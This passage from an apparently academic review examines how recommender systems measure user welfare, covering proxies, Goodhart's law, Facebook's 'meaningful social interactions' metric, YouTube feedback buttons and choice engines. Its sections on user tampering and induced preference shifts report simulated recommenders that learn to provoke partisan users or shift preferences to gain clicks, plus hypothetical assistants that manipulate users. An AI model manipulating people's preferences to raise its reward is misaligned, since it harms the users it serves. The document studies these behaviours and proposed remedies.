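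This is the pattern one would expect if what people click on differs from what they want on reflection, and the sample was large. But both the target and the result were self-reported. Someone who tells researchers that she wants to learn more history may also feel that she ought to be pleased with an article about history. A measure that doesn't rely on what she says, such as whether she remembers the article a month later, would make the result more convincing.

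Language models have since made it much easier to rank posts by users' stated values, because they can label far more posts than people could. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which a language model labels the values that tweets express, users say how much each value matters to them, and the system re-ranks their feeds to match. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) notes that Kolluri and colleagues let users re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

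In the simplest version, the score is again a weighted sum, but the user sets the weights, which apply to values instead of predicted actions. If she gives wisdom a weight of 3 and excitement a weight of 1, a post rated 0.8 for wisdom and 0.2 for excitement scores 2.6, and a post with the ratings reversed scores 1.4. She can see why the first post ranks higher, even though the language model that rated the posts is opaque.

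The first study in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* re-ranked participants' feeds by a single value they had chosen. Participants could tell the new feed from the engagement-based one more often than they would by chance. This doesn't show that the new feed was good for them, because a post can express kindness without making its readers kinder, and a feed full of posts about wisdom could be tiresome.

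Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, approach the problem through regret. They simulated 250 travellers in an invented city who decided each day what to do after work, with or without a recommendation. A trip's net utility is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and the regret of a recommendation is

regret = net utility of the best available activity − net utility of the recommended one

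One version of the recommender only makes suggestions whose expected regret is below a ceiling, and makes none if no suggestion qualifies. After 59 days of learning from feedback, the policies compared as follows on the last day.

| Policy | Average net utility of a trip | Trips with negative net utility | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | (baseline) |
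| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Recommender with a regret ceiling | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Recommender that knows everyone's preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender raised the average slightly but left almost as many travellers worse off as better off. The ceiling closed about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and the all-knowing one, and cut the share of people harmed by about a fifth. A lenient ceiling worked best, because stricter ones blocked so many suggestions that travellers mostly fell back on their own choices and did worse. Even the all-knowing recommender harmed more than a quarter of travellers, because it did not account for traffic or for what each person would have done without it.

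Uğurel and Yabe computed the feedback from each traveller's true utility, a number available in their simulation but not on a real platform. Their results therefore apply to a recommender that already has a decent measure of welfare, and suggest that it should sometimes recommend nothing.

### A proxy for a proxy

A video site that switches from ranking by predicted clicks to ranking by predicted survey answers still relies on a network that nobody can read. The predicted answer is a proxy for the user's actual answer, which is itself a proxy for benefit to the user. Goodhart's law applies to predicted answers as well as to predicted clicks. If the site trains a second network to catch videos that the first one overrates, the second network's output is also a proxy.

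In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) argues that computing systems can only work with proxies, and that no proxy is identical to what it represents. She thinks better proxies can reduce the problem if designers pay attention to the commercial incentives behind their choices and give up naive assumptions about what behaviour reveals. Her point about incentives applies to Meta's survey model, which was an easy decision for the company because the new signal also raised engagement.

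Some measures of people's interests are better than others, although the sceptic is right that none is final. Opaque networks produce both predicted clicks and predicted survey answers, and an engineer can check either kind of prediction against what people then do or say. But an answer about whether time was well spent is better evidence of a person's interests than a click, just as a depression questionnaire is better evidence of depression than a count of sighs. In both cases, the better measure covers more of the concept and agrees more closely with other signs of it.

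Fresh answers also show when a proxy is becoming less accurate. Suppose users approve of 80% of the videos ranked first when the site introduces its model, and the site asks a new random sample the same question every month. About 1,500 replies are enough to estimate a share near 80% to within two percentage points, so a fall to 70% would be easy to detect. The site could then retrain the model on the new answers or look for the videos it overrates. Because of regressional Goodhart, the top videos will do slightly worse than the model predicts even at the start, so a growing gap between predicted and actual approval is the warning sign.

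This check only tests whether the forecasts match people's answers. To test whether the answers reflect anything that matters, the site can compare people's ratings of single videos with what they say the next morning about the whole evening, and compare those later answers with how long they slept. Any of these comparisons can fail while the others hold. If the forecasts match the ratings but people who gave high ratings are exhausted, the problem is the question they were asked.

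None of these checks works for long once the site starts to optimise the measure being checked. If it begins to rank by next-morning answers, it will need another measure that the recommender hasn't been trained to improve, such as sleep.

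## When the recommender changes the preferences it is judged by

A site that asks people each morning whether they spent the previous evening well relies on them to judge by their own standards. After a year, its recommendations may have partly shaped those standards. A rise in approval could mean that the recommendations have become better suited to people, or that they have changed what people approve of. Clicks, ratings and stated ideals all have this problem because they depend on what the person wants at the time. Hours of sleep are less affected by it, but they are little help in deciding which of two films to recommend.

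### The loop from exposure to data

Lerman describes a feedback loop in which a recommender's own choices shape the data it learns from. This can make the data misleading even if nobody's taste changes. For example, a new song can stay unplayed because it has no record of plays.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment on a large short-video platform that may have accidentally broken such a loop. To get people to go to bed, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

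Luo and colleagues explain this by saying that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. When these users responded to the reminders, the recommender learned from this and kept showing them related videos. On this account, the campaign revealed a taste they already had. But if the reminders had created the taste, it would have entered the training data in the same way, and it is hard to tell from viewing records alone which happened.

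The loop also affects A/B tests. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that platforms test a new model on data shaped by the model already in use, often with only a small group of users. The results therefore often favour the existing model. A feed designed to broaden people's interests might look worse in such a test than it would after a full launch.

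### Recommenders that plan ahead

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to increase the total reward over many steps. A recommender trained this way can learn to choose today's post partly for how it will change the user's reaction to tomorrow's.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested how such a system would recommend political posts to simulated users. Each user receives 30 posts in sequence, and for each post the system picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents a user as three probabilities of clicking, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely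 to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The system earns a point per click, and its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

The recommender might get more clicks by provoking this user. Suppose that each right-wing post raises her chance of clicking a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value (an invented figure).

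| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her preferences never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 7 right-wing, then 23 left-wing | 18.0 | 9.9 |

The seven right-wing posts get only 0.7 clicks in total, but they bring her to the ceiling. Provoking her would gain clicks only if at least nine posts remained, and would lose clicks if there were eight.

The trained system behaved much like this. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts until about halfway through, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist user's preferences alone, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise him. It used the same tactics on types of user it had not been trained on.

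Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

The simulation shows that a system can find and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote it into the model. They based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. A crude policy that chose sources at random for ten posts, then stayed with whichever had done best, got about as many clicks as the tampering policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the tampering policy anyway. The crude policy's result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a platform could give up tampering and lose few clicks.

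Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a more general simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. User preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user depends on how closely its direction matches her preference. Over ten rounds, the user picks items from the lists she is offered, and her preference drifts towards whatever she expects the feed to satisfy. They adapted this drift rule from an economic model by Bernheim and others. They also made users in two parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender could score higher by shifting users' preferences there.

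A recommender that considered only the next choice got 5.71 units of engagement per user, while one that planned ahead got 7.49. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same items by the preferences users had at the start, the short-sighted recommender's items scored 1.99 and the planner's −0.08. The planner had moved nearly everyone to one part of the circle, where they liked its recommendations. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

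This too is a simulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner had something to gain, and they note that not every real setting will be like that.

Some platforms, including YouTube and Meta, have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, but a platform may get a similar result without it. If one version in an A/B test happens to change people in a way that brings them back, that version will have higher retention, even if its network only predicts the next click.

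### Influence outside the simulations

The clearest field evidence of a shift comes from the experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on and off, and found political effects only from switching it on. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely than those who stayed to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7%, compared with 8.0%).

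So a real recommender changed what some people thought about news and policy, and whom they followed. The experiment doesn't show that X gained from the direction in which their opinions moved. Neither it nor Luo and colleagues' experiment shows a system changing people in order to make them easier to please. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The two field experiments establish that feeds can have lasting effects on attitudes and use, but the evidence that recommenders influence people in ways that look deliberate still comes from simulations.

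### One person, two rankings

Knowing that someone's preferences have changed doesn't settle whether she is better off. In an invented example, Ruth joins a video site and watches ten videos an evening. At first she values a lecture at 3 and a prank clip at 1. After a year with a feed full of pranks, she values a lecture at 1 and a prank clip at 4.

| What she gets each evening | Value by her earlier tastes | Value by her later tastes |
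|---|---|---|
| Feed A: 8 lectures, 2 pranks | 26 | 16 |
| Feed B: 2 lectures, 8 pranks | 14 | 34 |
| No recommender: 5 of each | 20 | 25 |

The earlier Ruth prefers feed A and the later Ruth prefers feed B. Suppose the site assigns people like Ruth to the two feeds at random, and those on feed A keep their old tastes. In a survey a year later, satisfaction is 34 on feed B and 26 on feed A. The randomisation is sound and everyone answers honestly, but the two groups are judging their feeds by different standards.

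*If the earlier self decides*, Ruth should get feed A. This rule protects people from manipulation after the system has learned their preferences, but it can also trap them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to write. He comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preferences to evaluate everything. The rule's results also depend on when the system learned a person's preferences. A man who already believed conspiracy theories at that point would be shown them permanently.

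*If the later self decides*, Ruth should get feed B, but the same standard would justify almost any influence that succeeds in changing a user's preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that easing her worries about her health eventually produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content about it.

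*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, examines a related problem: adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately trying to want what one can have. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, but its contentment is a poor reason to keep them out of reach. A recommender largely controls what is available to its users, so it can produce adaptive preferences without persuading them of anything. If a job site stops showing a woman jobs in other cities, she may come to say that she never wanted to move.

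Ordinary recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use a mixture of the two rules, since they add up each reaction as it occurs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos but would like them once they had changed his preferences. The first video subtracts 100 points from the system's score and each later one adds 100, so the total is positive by the third. The system will therefore change Bob's preferences, although he would have refused at the outset.

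*If both selves must agree*, an assessor can compare each feed with having no recommender. The later Ruth would reject feed A, because 16 is less than 25, and the earlier Ruth would reject feed B, because 14 is less than 20. Five of each is the only mix of ten videos that neither would reject. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which every self the system could produce must find the policy at least as good as inaction. This rules out converting Bob, but it may also rule out nearly everything else, including a music service that plays string quartets to someone who finds them tedious now and would love them in a year.

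*If only changes that the person would endorse on reflection count*, the quartets may be acceptable, since the listener might well agree to the plan in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a case in which this standard is hard to apply. Someone has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends, who have all done it, tell her that it is wonderful and that a human can't understand what it is like. She can't learn what she needs to know without becoming one, and she would then judge the change by what she cares about as a vampire. Paul thinks that some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, are like this.

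In a 2019 essay, Paul and Sunstein applied the problem to the "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges. If a nudge changes what someone values, their later approval may result from the nudge. The difficulty is less severe for most feeds, because Ruth can watch pranks for a week, see how she likes them and go back. It matters more for slow, large changes such as a religious or political conversion, which a person can't try for a week and which happen in steps that each look small.

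Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often allowed only inaction. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it. Some cases are also easy. If misleading titles leave a user bored and distrustful, her earlier and later selves can agree that she should have been shown fewer of them.

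### Learning to like something

Most people would call it legitimate for a music service to teach someone to enjoy string quartets, and manipulative to make someone angrier so that she clicks more. In a log, both can appear as a run of recommendations that get little response, followed by more engagement than the person ever showed before. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their formal model. The influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if they change the story but keep the numbers. So an assessor probably can't tell from engagement figures alone whether a change was legitimate, even if she knows exactly how each recommendation affected the next.

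An assessor could tell users how the recommender changed their preferences and see whether they object. A listener will probably not mind learning that a music service played her quartets in order of difficulty. But a user who learns that an app showed her posts from the opposing side because they made her click more on posts from her own may well want to stop using it. This test works best before the change is complete, because someone whose preferences have fully changed may approve of whatever changed them.

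A platform could also give a random group a broader feed for several months and see which of their tastes last. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options return, whereas preferences based on experience of both options are more likely to last. But a taste can also last for bad reasons, such as habit. The X experiment shows that the accounts people have followed go on supplying the same kind of post, so the platform would have to vary those as well.

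An assessor can also test what the person has learned. Someone who has come to appreciate quartets can often hear things in them that she used to miss. Someone whose feed has made her angrier at the other party may have less accurate beliefs about what its supporters think, which an assessor can check by comparing her beliefs with survey data on those supporters. Better knowledge doesn't prove that a change was good for her, but false beliefs count against it by nearly any standard that values informed choice.

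Engineers could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition directly by retraining the recommender in a simulator where recommendations don't affect users, then seeing which recommendations disappear. These would include both the early quartets and the provocations, so the result would be a list of cases to examine. Neither this comparison nor the other tests require reading the network's parameters, though most need the platform's cooperation.

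### Objectives that penalise or ignore influence

Some researchers have tried to prevent suspicious preference shifts without first deciding which shifts are good. The simplest approach is to stop the system from planning far ahead. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can't plan to provoke someone now to get more clicks next week. But it also can't account for the trust it loses through misleading titles. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

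Carroll and colleagues (2022) compare the preferences a recommender would produce with an estimate of how preferences would have developed without it. They train a network on records of the lists people saw and what they chose. The network infers people's preferences and simulates how these would change under a new recommender. In tests on simulated users, its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of a method that knew the true rules by which preferences changed. Ideally, the comparison would be with the preferences of a person who could access and take in everything. Since no such person exists, the researchers use the preferences people would develop under a recommender that shows items at random.

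The method assumes that engineers know at least roughly how preferences turn into choices, and that the records cover enough different recommenders to predict the effects of a new one. It also treats the random feed as harmless, which is doubtful because that feed also moved the simulated users' preferences, though towards a different part of the circle than the planner did. On an established platform, users' starting preferences already reflect years of recommendations.

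In the same study, Carroll and colleagues turn the comparison into a penalty. The system is still rewarded for engagement, but also for items that users would have valued by their initial preferences and by those they would have developed with the random feed. With this change, the planner's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the value of its items by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would consider a loss of about 30% slight.

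Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose the system's score for the strong-left user in the table of clicks is her actual clicks plus the clicks her original preferences would have produced, weighted equally. Provoking her then scores 27.9 and leaving her alone scores 24, so the system still provokes her. The second term would need a little over three times the weight of the first to stop this completely. A penalty that strong would also discourage the quartets, because it applies to any departure from the chosen baseline.

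Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for influencing the user's preferences. They calculate the system's reward as if those preferences had developed under some default, whatever the system did. If the default is the strong-left user's original preferences, provoking her yields a reward of 9.9 and leaving her alone yields 12, so the system no longer gains by provoking her. This approach also doesn't require anyone to choose the size of a penalty.

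They illustrate the idea with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. If the agent's reward is calculated as if he were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way round. But if he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. A recommender with this kind of objective would likewise have no incentive to radicalise a user, but it might readily serve extreme posts to someone who had become radical for other reasons.

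The approach assumes that designers can say which parts of a person's state the system may not use as a means, and can estimate how those parts would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't in general identify the required effects beyond a single step, so the estimate depends on a simulator and further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if designers freeze the preferences at their starting values, a user who takes up politics of her own accord would still rarely see political posts, because the system would be relying on an outdated model of what she likes.

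The most demanding assumption is what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. This assumption fails in their own test, which simulated recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, much as a company ships the winner of an A/B test. When they changed only the score used to pick the winners, so that it gave no credit for changed preferences, preferences drifted less and predictions remained about as accurate. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

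## Correcting a misaligned recommender, and who may decide

Engineers often correct recommenders, and they can do a lot without interpreting the network's internals. This counts against the last step of the argument, that nobody can correct a recommender that nobody can assess. Engineers do need some idea of what is good for users, and some corrections require a more accurate idea than others.

### Changing the system from outside

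The quickest correction is to change a weight in the score. An engineer can cut the weight on replies without measuring anyone's welfare, as long as she believes that a reply is weaker evidence of value than the platform has assumed. But one action can mean different things in different places. A Facebook employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, according to Metz's CNN story about the company's internal documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

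A platform can also train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into kinds, to detect one type of harm. For example, people label a sample of posts as misleading or not, and the classifier learns to imitate their labels. The platform then ranks flagged posts lower in the feed. Stray and colleagues describe recommenders that companies modified to promote diversity, fairness, well-being, time well spent and factual accuracy, often with classifiers of this kind. The method has worked on various problems, but companies address them one at a time and have seldom involved users.

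To build a classifier, people have to agree on what counts as a particular harm, which is much easier than agreeing on what makes a life go well. Rare harms are still hard to catch without also flagging many harmless posts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 dangerous posts and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the posts it demotes are dangerous.

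The demotion can also fail. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising documents the Washington Post obtained, describes how Facebook could halve the score of a post its algorithms classified as bad. This pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top.

Engineers can instead keep the objective and constrain it. For the woman who clicked on amusing clips but not on her friends' news, a rule that reserved half the feed for friends' posts would have stopped the system from removing them. To write the rule, an engineer needs to know that friends' posts matter and roughly how many are enough, but not what each post is worth. Penalizing a system for shifting users' preferences similarly limits how it may raise engagement.

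A constraint, such as reserving half of every feed for friends' posts, can fail because people differ. Someone who joined only for cookery clips would ignore half his feed. The system would also fill the reserved places with whichever friends' posts attract the most clicks, which might be posts of friends arguing.

Retraining the network on another target, such as survey answers, requires a better measure of people's interests than any other correction does, because the new target determines the whole ranking. If the answers don't cover sleep, a system trained to maximise predicted answers gives sleep no more weight than one trained to maximise clicks.

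### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed what its News Feed optimised for. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg said research had shown that watching passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to lead people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

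*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

The new metric, meaningful social interactions or MSI, gave points for what people did with a post.

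| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, regardless of their meaning. A post that drew 20 angry comments from strangers would score 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points. A family photo with 60 likes and 3 comments from friends would score 60 + 90 = 150, assuming friends' interactions counted in full.

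Facebook's staff had tried to base the weights on evidence. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, which may not be good for them.

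The team built the first version in just over a month. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told CNN that the research seemed quite limited, because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. People may well find a friend's comment on their own photo meaningful, but that is poor evidence about a stranger's comment under a news story.

By the company's own measures, the change partly succeeded. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Accounts differ on how much time people spent. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had reduced it by roughly 5%, while an internal note from November 2019 listed time spent looking at the feed among the things MSI had increased. When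 Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

Publishers and politicians also adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his site's self-care articles and animal stories struggled. An internal analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party estimated the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Trials on a small share of users before the launch would probably have missed this adaptation, which is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

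Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed, which had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, had a reason to blame an algorithm, and so do parties that campaign nastily. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. The most convincing evidence is what happened when Facebook removed parts of the formula.

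One such part, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

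The other part was the weight on the "angry" reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five new emojis had the higher weight, although press coverage sometimes implied that Facebook had singled out anger. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company cut the weight for anger to 1.5 points and then, in changes planned for around October 2020, to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and violent content, and were just as active as before.

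Facebook disputed the story that journalists drew from these documents. A spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why the company had a team to track down those exploits. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of selective quotation. He argued that some of the fixes researchers propose have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting a proposal doesn't mean ignoring the research.

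Clegg's general point is fair, but outsiders couldn't check whether it applied to these proposals without seeing the trials. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics like politics.

The case counts against step 5, because Facebook's staff noticed a problem, traced it partly to two components and reduced it without deciphering the network. But someone had to decide how much interaction the company would give up to reduce false content, and according to Stepanov, that was Zuckerberg.

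### Whether the buttons work

A platform can leave some of these decisions to users by giving them controls. It then doesn't need one measure of everybody's interests, but it has to assume that people recognise bad recommendations and know how to object.

Two audits of YouTube produced different results on how much its user controls change recommendations. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then repeatedly tried one method of removing that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic among the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

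Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*, a report for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They gave the volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. Clicking it activated one of YouTube's own controls, chosen at random, in the background. Engadget reports how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
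|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The 88% and 11% figures for "Not interested" are less contradictory than they look. Liu and colleagues' accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else between rejections. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual and may have watched videos similar to the ones they rejected. Mozilla also judged success by how similar later recommendations were to the rejected video, while Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels. So the button can do a great deal for a very persistent user but may do little in ordinary use. In *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Bonggolto reports YouTube's objection that Mozilla's study didn't consider how the platform's systems actually work.

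Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% of them didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Those who knew about it rated it less effective than "Don't recommend channel", which contradicts the results from the automated accounts but agrees with those from Mozilla's volunteers.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's button, has similar limits. Its automated accounts could watch, skip or reject videos, but they never replaced the unwanted topic with a new interest. A real user might improve her feed by coming across something she likes and starting to watch it. The audit therefore does not claim that real users would have the same control. TikTok can also change the button's effect at any time.

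People also try to steer recommenders by changing their own behaviour. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users described lingering on posts, refreshing the feed and talking aloud about a topic in case the platform was listening. One woman finished a long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo its effect on her recommendations. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One called this letting the system "cool down".

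Even a perfect button would miss some failures, such as the clips Marta watches late at night and regrets only the next morning. A lock she can set at nine would suit her better. The feed without profiling that the Digital Services Act requires lets people escape a recommender they distrust, but it doesn't give them a better one.

### How much engagement a better feed costs

Companies are reluctant to make corrections that reduce engagement, so the size of the loss matters. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty on preference shifts reduced engagement by about 30%, while Facebook removed the points for angry reactions without any loss of activity. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a model in which users can gain a lot while the platform loses almost nothing.

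In each round of the model, a platform shows a user two items, each either popular or niche. She picks one item or leaves, depending on which option is worth most to her. Leaving is worth 0 on average. Suppose popular items are worth an average of 1 to everyone, and niche items are worth an average of (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else. If p is 0.01, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99 on average. The actual values vary randomly around these averages.

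Engagement is the probability that she picks something. With two popular items, it is

2e / (1 + 2e) = 0.845

If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the probability for a user who dislikes niche items is

(e + e⁻¹) / (1 + e + e⁻¹) = 0.755

This is a loss of 10.6%. A user who loves niche items becomes almost certain to pick something, and the value she gets rises from about 1.9 to about 99. Her engagement can only rise from 0.845 to 1, because a mildly pleasant choice and a wonderful one count equally as engagement. Besbes and colleagues prove that when niche lovers are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item.

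Their alternative is to start with a mixed list containing one item of each type. The platform updates its estimate of whether the user loves niche items after each choice, and switches to popular items only if the estimate falls below its starting value. About 91% of the users who dislike niche items pass over the first one they see, so most of them see the mixed list for only one round. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, for very small p. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each round relative to the one before it, so a platform with a factor of 0 counts only the current round.

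| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost no engagement because the experiment is short and the benefit lasts. It also never has to measure utility, since the user's choices reveal which type she prefers.

This works only because users in the model always choose what is best for them. They have no impulsive system 1, so the result doesn't apply to Marta's extra two hours. Their preferences never change, and they never tire of the same kind of item. The proof also assumes that the platform knows the value of popular items and how tastes for niche ones are distributed. Besbes and colleagues relax this last assumption in simulations. In many cases, a platform does similarly well if it shows a mixture for a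 while and then follows the user's choices.

The gain depends heavily on how much the few niche lovers benefit. If one user in a hundred valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the long-run gain in average utility would be about 4% instead of about 52%. Nearly everyone else gains nothing and loses a little in the first round. That loss seems justified to help someone discover the music she loves most, but a 52% rise in the average would be misleading about what happened to most users.

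### Choice engines

A system could go further and try to correct people's mistakes. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, called such systems "choice engines" and argued that they could save people money and time and make them healthier and safer. He developed the case in two later papers.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) begins with internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves because they lack information or have a behavioural bias. In an invented example, a shopper compares two refrigerators. One is $100 cheaper but costs $30 more a year to run, so she would spend $200 more on it over ten years. If she buys it because she only looked at the price tag, the $200 is an internality. A choice engine could show her the ten-year cost or put the efficient model first.

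A ban on the cheaper model would also prevent her mistake, but it would harm a tenant who will leave in two years, can't take the refrigerator with him, and would save $40 by buying the cheaper one. An engine with data on how long each of them will stay can give them different advice. Since people also care about different things, Sunstein wants consumers to remain largely free to reject the advice. He would allow the engine to nudge consumers, or even impose requirements on them, to account for externalities (harms to other people). The law might authorise or require companies to offer choice engines.

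In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that a personalised engine fits the liberal tradition. John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because individuals know more about their own situations than outsiders do. Sunstein thinks an engine can respect that freedom, and people's dignity, while supplying knowledge they lack. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he distinguishes coercive paternalists, who favour bans and mandates, from libertarian paternalists, who prefer warnings and defaults, and from antipaternalists, who don't accept that the findings on bias justify either approach. An engine that only advises and reorders options is a form of libertarian paternalism.

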